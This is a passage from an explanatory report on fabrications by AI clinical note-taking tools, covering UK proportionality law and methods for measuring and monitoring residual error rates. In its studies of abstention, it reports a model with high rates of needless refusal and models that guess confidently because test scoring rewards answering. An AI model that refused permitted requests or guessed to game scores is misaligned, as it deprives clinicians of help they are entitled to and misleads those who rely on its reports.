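The hospital would have to adopt the automatic check in every row. The ratio would reach 2 only if the benefit were less than a twentieth of the original estimate. That could happen if several assumptions were wrong together. For example, if serious harm were ten times rarer and the check removed only 10% of fabrications, the check would prevent £2,000 of harm a year, and the ratio would be 5.

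The hospital's decision not to hire second readers is less secure, and how much less depends on the factor. With a factor of 10, the hospital would have to hire them as soon as its doctors' catch rate fell to 85%, compared with 50% for a factor of 3 and 25% for a factor of 2. A hospital that had never measured its doctors' catch rate could not tell 85% from 90%, so it could be fairly confident in its decision with a factor of 2, but not with a factor of 10.

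The calculation has also left out less serious harms, although HSE expects firms to count all relevant benefits to health and safety. If one in every 20 missed fabrications causes temporary harm and doctors catch 90% of fabrications, there are 50 such cases a year. At £2,000 each, they add £100,000 to the benefit of a second reader and lower the ratio of cost to benefit from 15 to 10. A hospital that counted only deaths and lasting injuries could therefore reject a measure that would be justified if temporary harms were included.

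The expected life of a measure also matters. HSE spreads costs and benefits over an appraisal period, such as ten years, and discounts those that come later. The usual rate is 3.5% a year, but for health benefits it is effectively 1.5%, because HSE assumes that people value their health more as living standards rise. The difference between the two rates matters for a power station that will run for decades, but hardly at all for software that a hospital will replace in two years. The length of the period can still matter a great deal. If the £10,000 a year for the automatic check were really a single payment of £100,000 spread over ten years, and a new model made the check obsolete after one year, the ratio would be 0.9 instead of 0.09.

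### Why the answer keeps changing

The price of running a language model of a given ability tends to fall quickly, so a hospital may have to adopt a measure next year that it can refuse this year. For example, a more powerful model might check each note against the recording and remove 90% of the fabrications that doctors would otherwise miss, preventing £180,000 of harm a year. At £3 a note, the check would cost 17 times the value of the harm prevented, and the hospital can refuse it. At 30p a note, it would cost 1.7 times that value, and the hospital would probably have to adopt it, although the note-taking tool and the risk to patients have not changed.

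Duty-holders must keep reviewing their controls as technology advances. In its guidance for major hazards, HSE goes further and expects firms to adopt new technology unless they can demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". But HSE accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may cost too much, so not every firm must always have the best controls available. Hospitals would find this argument harder to make about software, which is easier to replace than a chemical plant, but they could count the cost of testing a new model before using it on patients.

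HSE's general advice is to review the available controls "from time to time", which may be too vague for a product whose price changes every few months. A hospital could instead work out the price at which its answer would change. With a factor of 2, that is 36p a note for the more powerful model. It could then compare current prices with that price without repeating the whole analysis.

Better models can also make extra checks harder to justify. If the note-taking tool's fabrication rate fell from 1% of notes to 0.2%, the more powerful check would prevent only £36,000 of harm and, even at 30p a note, would cost about eight times that. HSE allows firms to relax their controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less risky than they had thought, as long as the risk remains ALARP. Under its guidance for major hazards, such relaxations are exceptional.

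### The dispute over "gross"

The Health and Safety at Work Act does not contain the words "gross disproportion", and some lawyers think they should not be part of the test. These lawyers rely on a remark in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a case about hearing loss among knitting workers. The remark called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which requires an employer only to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable.

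This was the opinion of Lord Mance, one of the five justices who heard the case. Nail (2025) attributes the passage to the court in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, although his quotation includes the words "in my view". Lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). In ONR's October 2025 guide, gross disproportion is still the usual test.

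John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, led the government taskforce that produced the review. The taskforce found the case law inconsistent, because some judgments referred to "gross disproportion" and an earlier one only to precautions "disproportionate to the risk". It also noted that the concept of gross disproportion is not in use internationally. It recommended new regulations under which firms would have to do what is proportionate, taking account of:

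- the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant official guidance
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed what he describes as substantively the same test in its submission to the taskforce.

For the note-taking tool, this change would matter only in the middle of the range. Under either test, the hospital would have to adopt the automatic check and could refuse a second reader at a ratio of 15. At a ratio of 3, it could refuse much more easily under the proposed test. It could also argue that a £3 million bill would force it to stop using the tool and lose the hours that the tool saves, since the loss of a desirable activity would count.

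The case for the change is good in a public hospital, where money for second readers comes out of the budget for other care. If the hospital could prevent a serious harm elsewhere for £200,000, spending the £3 million there would prevent 15, while second readers would prevent five at most, even if doctors were inattentive. A high disproportion factor could then leave patients worse off overall. The case is weaker for a vendor that would pay for the extra check out of its profits.

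The review's examples give less support to the change. When Hitachi GE proposed a reactor with its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, some ONR inspectors objected, citing a limit at Sizewell B on how high equipment could lift the fuel. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense. But the taskforce described the alternatives as grossly disproportionate, so the existing test already allowed the company to refuse them.

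The taskforce also found that firms often add controls they consider unnecessary because they expect arguing with the regulator to be more trouble. Firms might be more willing to object if the test were more lenient, or if the current test were applied more consistently and backed by the wider use of cost-benefit analysis that the taskforce also recommended.

A margin in favour of safety also helps to compensate for poor estimates. The estimated harm from fabrications could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the hospital or vendor that makes the estimate would also pay for the measure, while the patient bears the risk. If costs only had to exceed benefits, a hospital could refuse a measure whose costs were 1.1 times its benefits, even if those figures were guesses. One objection is that cautious estimates already include a safety margin, so a disproportion factor counts the same caution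 twice. This is reasonable for a nuclear site with decades of conservative analysis, but less convincing for note-taking tools, whose harms few hospitals have tried to estimate.

39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) defends caution more generally, though it does not discuss the word "gross". The barristers' chambers argued that treating caution as inefficiency could change the baseline for judging what is proportionate, and that caution is a foundation of nuclear law because failures could be catastrophic. The first point also applies to medical notes, but the second mostly does not, since errors in notes usually harm one patient at a time. Unlike some European objectors, everyone in this dispute accepts that cost can count against safety to some extent.

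### The current legal position

The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its detailed response in March 2026 left the future of the test unclear. In the main text, it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation to help employers in the nuclear industry, which suggests the phrase would stay. In an annex, it promised to clarify the definition of proportionality, "having regard to" the taskforce's proposals. It also promised to maintain protection for workers and the public, which would be difficult if the new test required fewer safety measures.

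The government even swapped cost and benefit when it described the existing test. It said firms must take a measure provided that the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost. Read literally, this would excuse a hospital from the automatic check because the check's benefit is 11 times its cost.

ONR's chief executive welcomed the plans in the response, but Alison Downes of the campaign group Stop Sizewell C called the changes bad news for communities, wildlife and safety, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

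The government intended to consult on the test by summer 2026 and finalise any changes by the end of the year. The King's Speech in May included a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but in July 39 Essex Chambers noted in *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) that there was very little information about its contents. At the end of September, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. In late November, Bradstock (2026) reported in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* that the government still planned to complete the overhaul by the end of 2027. The government does not appear to have published a draft of the new definition by early December, so regulators still use the gross disproportion test.

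It is also unclear whether a new definition would apply outside the nuclear industry. The taskforce proposed clarifying the Health and Safety at Work Act, which covers employers of every kind, and both Nail and 39 Essex Chambers think this could affect other industries, but the government's response mentions only nuclear employers. If the change is limited to them, a regulator applying the Act to a hospital's note-taking tool would still use the 1949 test.

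## How can the fabrication rate that remains be measured?

The calculations have assumed that the hospital knows its fabrication rate and its doctors' catch rate. To measure them, it has to choose a unit to count, draw a sample from real use, have experts label each case, and work out how far its estimates could be from the true rates. Auditors check a company's accounts in much the same way.

For the note-taking tool, a sensible unit is the signed note, which fails if it contains a major fabrication. A rate per word would be easier to game. NHS England points out in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) that a model could lower that rate by writing longer notes with just as many dangerous mistakes.

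The sample has to come from ordinary use because test material tends to be too easy. With its safety system switched on, TORTUS found hallucinated content in 0.3% of text chunks from its virtual tests but in 1.3% of those from real consultations. The hospital should also choose notes at random, because relying on doctors' complaints would count only the fabrications that somebody had already noticed.

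Two clinicians could then compare each note with the recording, and a third could settle disagreements. They will need written rules on what counts as major, since even experienced clinicians often disagree about which details in a record are essential. If they label both the tool's draft and the signed version, the hospital also learns the catch rate.

Suppose they check 1,000 notes. Ten drafts contain a major fabrication, and the doctors removed nine of the ten before signing.

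| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a major fabrication | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Signed notes with a major fabrication | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| Fabrications that doctors caught | 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |

About 95 samples out of 100 will produce a 95% interval that contains the true value. The interval for the catch rate is very wide because it is based on only ten fabrications. With a disproportion factor of 10, the hospital's decision about second readers depended on whether doctors caught 85% or 90%. To estimate a catch rate of 90% to within 2.5 percentage points, the experts would need about 550 fabrications, so they would have to check about 55,000 drafts.

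The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval doesn't work well here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. For one fabrication in 100 notes, the formula gives a range from about −1% to 3%, although a rate can't be negative. An exact method gives 0.03% to 5.4%. When the hospital finds no fabrications, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the tool never fabricates.

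### The rule of three

A clean sample does put an upper limit on the rate, and the limit is easy to derive. If the true rate is *p* and the notes are independent, the chance that *n* notes are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

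This is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can conclude only that its rate is probably below 3%.

The table lists how many clean cases are needed to show that a rate is below a given level. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure of 2,995 for critical fields in financial documents.

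| Rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Experts' time at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

To support a claimed rate of fewer than 1 in 100,000, such as Pieces Technologies once gave for its medical summaries, experts must check about 300,000 independent cases and find no fabrications. The checking would take one person about 15 years. A single fabrication in the sample would raise the number of cases needed to about 474,000.

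The note-taking tool needs much less evidence. The risk of death it poses becomes broadly acceptable when fewer than 0.2% of signed notes contain a major fabrication, and finding none in about 1,500 notes would show that. But if the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,500 will contain at least one major fabrication 78% of the time, so a tool that meets the standard would usually fail. A fairer test would check 10,000 notes and allow up to 12 major fabrications. The tool would then pass about four times in five, while a tool at the 0.2% limit would pass only about one time in 25.

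A regulator might also want more than 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is safe. For a harm that would occur once in 1,000 tries, this regulator needs at least 9,204 clean tests, about three times as many as the rule of three requires.

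### Clustered errors

These calculations assume that notes are independent, but fabrications tend to cluster. A doctor who mumbles may end up with many bad notes, and the tool may get a rare drug name wrong every time it comes up. Fifty notes from one doctor therefore provide less information about the overall fabrication rate than one note from each of fifty doctors.

Survey statisticians measure the precision lost to clustering with the design effect, which is the factor by which the variance of an estimate increases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies it to language models. If each cluster has *B* cases, the design effect is about 1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1), where *ρ* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters.

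Suppose the hospital's 1,500 clean notes came from 30 doctors, with 50 notes each, and *ρ* is 0.05. The design effect is 3.45, so the sample is equivalent to about 435 independent notes, and the upper limit on the fabrication rate rises from 0.2% to 0.7%. With five notes from each of 300 doctors, the limit would be 0.24%. A clean sample contains no errors, so it can't be used to estimate *ρ*. The hospital would have to estimate it from the drafts, which contain more fabrications.

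*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to widen the margins of error for clustered test questions, and says that some published intervals for reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, however, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters directly gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

Clustering can also help if the tester knows where the errors are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of failures in school mathematics problems with varying numbers. The method sampled those inputs more heavily, corrected for the oversampling, and estimated error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. A hospital could similarly check more notes with long medicine lists, but somebody would have to compare each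 note with a recording, whereas a computer can mark the mathematics answers.

### The limits of testing

Very low failure rates were hard to prove even before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

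Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In data Littlewood and Strigini gave from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

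They concluded that nobody could validate such extreme reliability in complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. Bayesian statistics can combine road tests with other evidence, but the other evidence would have to justify very strong confidence before the tests began.

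Most plausible limits for fabrications are far above one in a billion. The argument matters more for rare errors that could kill, such as a tenfold overdose, and for tools that change often. If the vendor replaces the model every few months, the hospital could never finish 15 years of checking on one version.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They rejected other readers' view that the 1993 argument set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. They added that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but that this made it more important to know whether the program that marks the tests can be trusted.

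### Correcting a model judge

For fabrications, that program is often a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge can read a million notes, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of fabrications that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean notes that it passes. The rate it reports is therefore:

*observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

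Solving for the true rate gives:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of notes. The true fabrication rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 notes, the judge flags 103 of the 128 that contain fabrications and 197 clean notes, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

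Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and derives an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's results and its measured accuracy. Experts first have to label a calibration set so that the developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

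For rare errors, the result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. The corrected rate would be zero if specificity were 97% instead of 98%, and 2.5% if it were 99%. Even with a calibration set of 5,000 expert-labelled notes, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. Counting the fabrications in those 5,000 notes directly would give a smaller margin, about 0.3 points. A judge may therefore add little to an estimate of a low rate.

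The judge can be more useful for choosing which notes experts read. If it screened 375,000 notes and experts confirmed none of its flags, the fabrication rate would be below 1 in 100,000, assuming the judge catches 80% of fabrications. With 98% specificity, the experts would have to check about 7,500 flagged notes, instead of the 300,000 they would need to read without the judge. But somebody would first have to measure how often the judge catches the dangerous fabrications, and there may be very few real examples to test it on.

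Overall agreement with experts is not enough for these calculations. NHS England cited research in which an AI judge agreed with human ratings about 81.8% of the time. If 1% of notes contain fabrications, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with experts 99% of the time while missing every fabrication.

A judge's accuracy can also change with the model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Using the same calibration for two models can make the worse one appear better with high statistical confidence. A vendor that changes the model behind a tool therefore needs to calibrate the judge again.

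### Rare events and false alerts

False positives cause even more trouble when people use a language model to look for something rare. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski imagines a model that reads each day's news for a type of crisis that occurs on about one day in 1,000. The model is wrong 1% of the time, either missing a real crisis or inventing one.

Over 100,000 days, there would be 100 real events, and the model would detect 99 of them. It would also raise false alerts on 999 of the 99,900 days when nothing happened. About ten out of every eleven alerts would be false, even though the model is right on 99% of days.

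A test could easily miss this problem. If half the days in the test contained a crisis, 99% of the alerts would be correct. Tests of tools that search records for a rare disease, or payments for fraud, should therefore make the target as rare as it is in practice and report how many of the alerts are correct.

### NHS England's Safe Summarisation test

NHS England ran into several of these problems when it tested Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. The tool extracts quotations from a patient's notes, turns them into a four-section summary, and lists points for the clinician to check. The test was part of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for trying out ways to regulate medical AI. NHS England wanted to know whether automatic measurements could show when a change to the tool was safe.

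It used synthetic notes, which clinicians had reviewed for realism, and replaced the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both versions summarised two weeks of notes. Claude 3.7 then judged the summaries on five measures:

- groundedness, the share of sentences with direct support in the notes
- completeness
- conciseness
- readability
- toxicity.

The team compared the scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions. Completeness and conciseness improved, readability fell, and the other measures did not change significantly. The team's criteria included a significant improvement in groundedness and no significant decline in any measure, and the new model met neither. Readability probably fell because the new model packed more information into each summary. The judge scored readability for a lay reader, although the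 tool's main users are clinicians and administrators.

Clinicians also wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer, such as whether the patient has any known allergies and what medicines they were taking before admission. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and a program scores how similar the two answers are in meaning. A score below 0.4 suggests lost information or a hallucination, so the case goes to a human. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is zero. This is a better test of clinical content than a general score for completeness, but it could miss a fabrication about anything the 49 questions don't cover.

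The team ran the same notes through the summariser and the judge 500 times to see how much the scores varied by chance. Groundedness was 1.0 every time and toxicity was 0. Readability and conciseness were usually high, with some much lower scores. Completeness varied so widely that the team considered its method of measuring completeness inadequate.

The perfect groundedness scores are weak evidence of a low fabrication rate. The rule of three doesn't apply to 500 runs on the same notes, because those runs provide little information about how the tool would handle other patients. Nobody had calibrated the judge either, so its sensitivity to fabrications was unknown.

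The most worrying result came from an invented illness, "disease X", which the team added to the notes halfway through a four-week period. None of the measures detected the change. The disease was new to the summariser, but the surrounding symptoms were enough to infer roughly what it was. It was also new to the judge, which therefore had no basis for flagging an error. Completeness fell only after the team deleted the symptoms and other context from the notes, and that drop mostly showed that the measure could detect missing information.

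The summaries may have been good, leaving little for the measures to detect. But the measures might also miss a real disease that both models misunderstood in the same way. Delegates at a February 2026 workshop raised this concern, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. NHS England concluded that monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and getting quick feedback from users would work better. It did not test for bias or for the severity of errors, and it acknowledged that the results came entirely from a simulation.

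### Methods that promise a maximum error rate

Some researchers have tried to guarantee a maximum error rate instead of measuring a model's existing rate. The best-known method for language models is conformal factuality, from 2024, which removes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest meets a target.

A developer might start with 99 past answers in which experts have labelled every claim true or false. A program gives each claim a confidence score. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims, then ranks the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 95th. If a new answer resembles the old ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chosen cut-off has at least a 95% chance of removing every false claim.

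The guarantee holds even if the model and the scoring program are poor, although a poor scorer will cause the method to remove many true claims too. To guarantee that no more than 1 in 1,000 answers will contain a false claim, the developer needs at least 999 labelled answers. The guarantee applies to answers on average, so the error rate for one group of patients could be much higher.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested the method on systems that look up documents before they answer. When the calibration data came from a different source from the test answers, accuracy could fall below the guaranteed level, especially when the guarantee was strict.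 Some scoring programs performed better, but they removed many more true claims and did not perform as well with other models.

The assumption can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. It changed only the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the quantization, which reduces the precision of a model's numbers to save computing power. Developers who calibrated a model under one setting and ran it under another would have substantially overestimated its reliability. A vendor might make either change to cut costs without telling the hospital.

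Later methods try to reduce the problem or limit their guarantees. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) targets changes in subject matter. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used a conformal method to choose which retrieved passages to give a model. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but they acknowledged that the guarantee does not hold generally, because exchangeability depends on how the search is set up. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) requires recalibration when the data change.

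*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to model judges. An uncertain judge first searches the web and, if it is still uncertain, passes the case to a human. The method limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give, provided that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the new ones. This guarantee gives a hospital good reason to trust a tool on the day of calibration, but the hospital still has to check later that its cases haven't changed.

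### Monitoring after an update

A tool's fabrication rate can drift because its inputs change, as when a new disease appears, or because the vendor changes the model, prompt or settings. A simple way to detect drift is to check a small random sample of its outputs for fabrications every week and plot the results on a control chart, which separates ordinary variation from changes that need investigation.

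Suppose experts check 200 drafts a week. At a fabrication rate of 1%, they should find about two major fabrications. If the hospital investigates whenever they find seven or more in a week, it will have a false alarm about once every four years. A jump to 4% would usually trigger the alarm within two weeks. But if the rate only doubled to 2%, the alarm would take about nine weeks on average, by which time the tool would have written more than 170,000 notes.

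Larger samples make it possible to detect smaller changes, including some that don't matter. If the model judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity screened a million notes a year, a rise in the fabrication rate from 1% to 1.1% would be statistically significant. If doctors caught 90% of fabrications, that rise would cause one extra serious harm every ten years. The rate could also stay at 1% while the errors changed from wrong dates to wrong doses, and a chart of the overall rate would not show this change.

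MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that thresholds should be clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable, and that a model judge does not provide enough assurance on its own. One tool it describes, Octopath, detected about 91% of its targets in a workshop scenario, just over its 90% threshold, but varied notably from week to week. A hospital could set its own thresholds according to the harm it wants to prevent, for instance by investigating every fabricated allergy or dose but tolerating more errors in dates.

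Planned updates are easier to monitor than gradual drift. Before any doctor relies on the new version, the vendor can run it in the background on the same consultations as the old one, and experts can compare the two versions' drafts. The hospital could then check more notes than usual for the first few weeks after the release.

Regulators have not settled how much freedom vendors should have to make such changes. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer and its assessors agree in advance on certain updates and the tests each must pass. NHS England thought a plan could cover some changes of underlying model, but most workshop delegates thought a new model version would usually fall outside one. Draft UK regulations in 2026 included such plans, but not for Class I devices, the lowest-risk category. NHS England intends to register Safe Summarisation as a Class I device.

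Small increases in the fabrication rate can also add up over several updates. If five updates each raised the rate by 0.1 percentage points, it would rise from 1% to 1.5%, even though each version might pass a comparison with the one before it. The delegates wanted manufacturers to track this cumulative change, which a vendor could do by comparing every new version with both the original and the previous version. If a version fails, the vendor should be able to restore an earlier one, but this may be impossible if the company that supplies the earlier version's underlying model has already withdrawn that model.

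## What is lost when a system is made to fabricate less?

A vendor can lower a tool's fabrication rate by making it decline more questions, without improving the tool. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never fabricates, so it would meet any limit on fabrications, but it would be useless.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 4,326 factual questions. With no instructions about guessing, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When told never to decline, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. This instruction almost quadrupled the fabrication rate, and only about 9% of the extra answers were right.

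These rates are shares of the questions asked. In the first test, 57% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also distinguishes between the rate per question and the rate per answer, and anyone setting a limit on fabrications has to specify which one it applies to. A vendor can meet a per-question limit by making the tool decline questions at random, but a per-answer limit is harder to game because the rate falls only if the tool declines the questions it would have got wrong.

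Even a sensible filter withholds some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues had four larger models from 2025 answer each question twice, and withheld the answer if the same model judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives the approximate effect per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 |
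| GPT-5 | 30 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 32 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 |

Whether losing ten right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones is a good bargain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### The confidence threshold

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule for tests that makes this comparison explicit. It works like the negative marking in some Indian entrance exams. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

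*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

If a model has probability *p* of being right and the threshold is *t*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*). Declining scores 0, so answering scores better than declining only if this expected score is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is higher than the threshold.

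| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −39 | −4 |

A model that is 95% sure should answer at the first two thresholds and decline at the third.

A hospital would use the rule in reverse, calculating the threshold from the harm. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, both compared with no answer, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). Suppose a tool answers doctors' questions, and a wrong answer that a doctor misses does £200 of harm on average, the figure implied by the earlier assumptions about the note-taking tool. The average wrong answer then costs £20 if doctors catch 90% of them and £100 if they catch 50%.

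| Value of a right answer | Threshold if doctors catch 90% | Threshold if doctors catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| £5 of the doctor's time | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| £100 of harm prevented | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The second row might describe a doctor on a night shift who has no time to look elsewhere. Declining to answer does more harm there, so the tool should answer even when it is less confident. The figure of 0.17 is too low to use in practice, because it ignores the time doctors would spend rejecting wrong answers, but lowering the threshold is right.

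Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalties in general tests on real harms, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym usually matters less than an invented capacity limit for a lift. This objection is weaker for a hospital, which knows who will use the tool and for what. The hospital would still need a higher threshold for questions about doses than for questions about clinic opening hours.

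### Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a model assigns 98% confidence to answers that are right only 82% of the time. The answers pass the threshold, but their average score is 0.82 − 0.18 × 9, or −0.8, which is worse for the hospital than the zero scored by a tool that never answers.

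*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found roughly those figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across models from six labs, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100.

Some models' confidence scores are useless for this purpose. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model, run on users' own devices, whose stated confidence averaged 98.8% and whose scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Of the small models tested, it also had the highest rates of both confident fabrication and needless refusal, so a high rate of one does not guarantee a low rate of the other.

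Other results are more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and found that two judged their own chances of being right better than the human tester did. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a hospital can't infer calibration from accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that every model it tested declined more often after a wrong first answer than after a right one.

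Stating the threshold in the prompt does not reliably make a model follow it. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that one model, when weighing its own confidence against the stated threshold, gave that confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

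Smaller models may barely respond to the threshold they are given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share declined by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly fewer questions at the higher threshold. A vendor could present a high rate of declining as caution when it mostly reflects the wording of the prompt.

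*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But how often a trained model declines can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained one model to decline when its confidence was below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words.

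A more dependable design applies the threshold outside the model. A program asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, adjusts that figure using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the result is below the threshold. In Moon's test, this method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were right. At 0.75 it answered 17% and was right 82% of the time, and at 0.9 it answered 4% and was right 89% of the time. With models this weak, a strict threshold makes the tool nearly useless.

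The adjustment also has to suit the questions the system will be asked. When Moon calibrated the method on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method scored worse at 0.75 than a tool that never answered. A hospital would therefore need labelled examples of its own doctors' questions to calibrate the method.

### The SmartGuideline test

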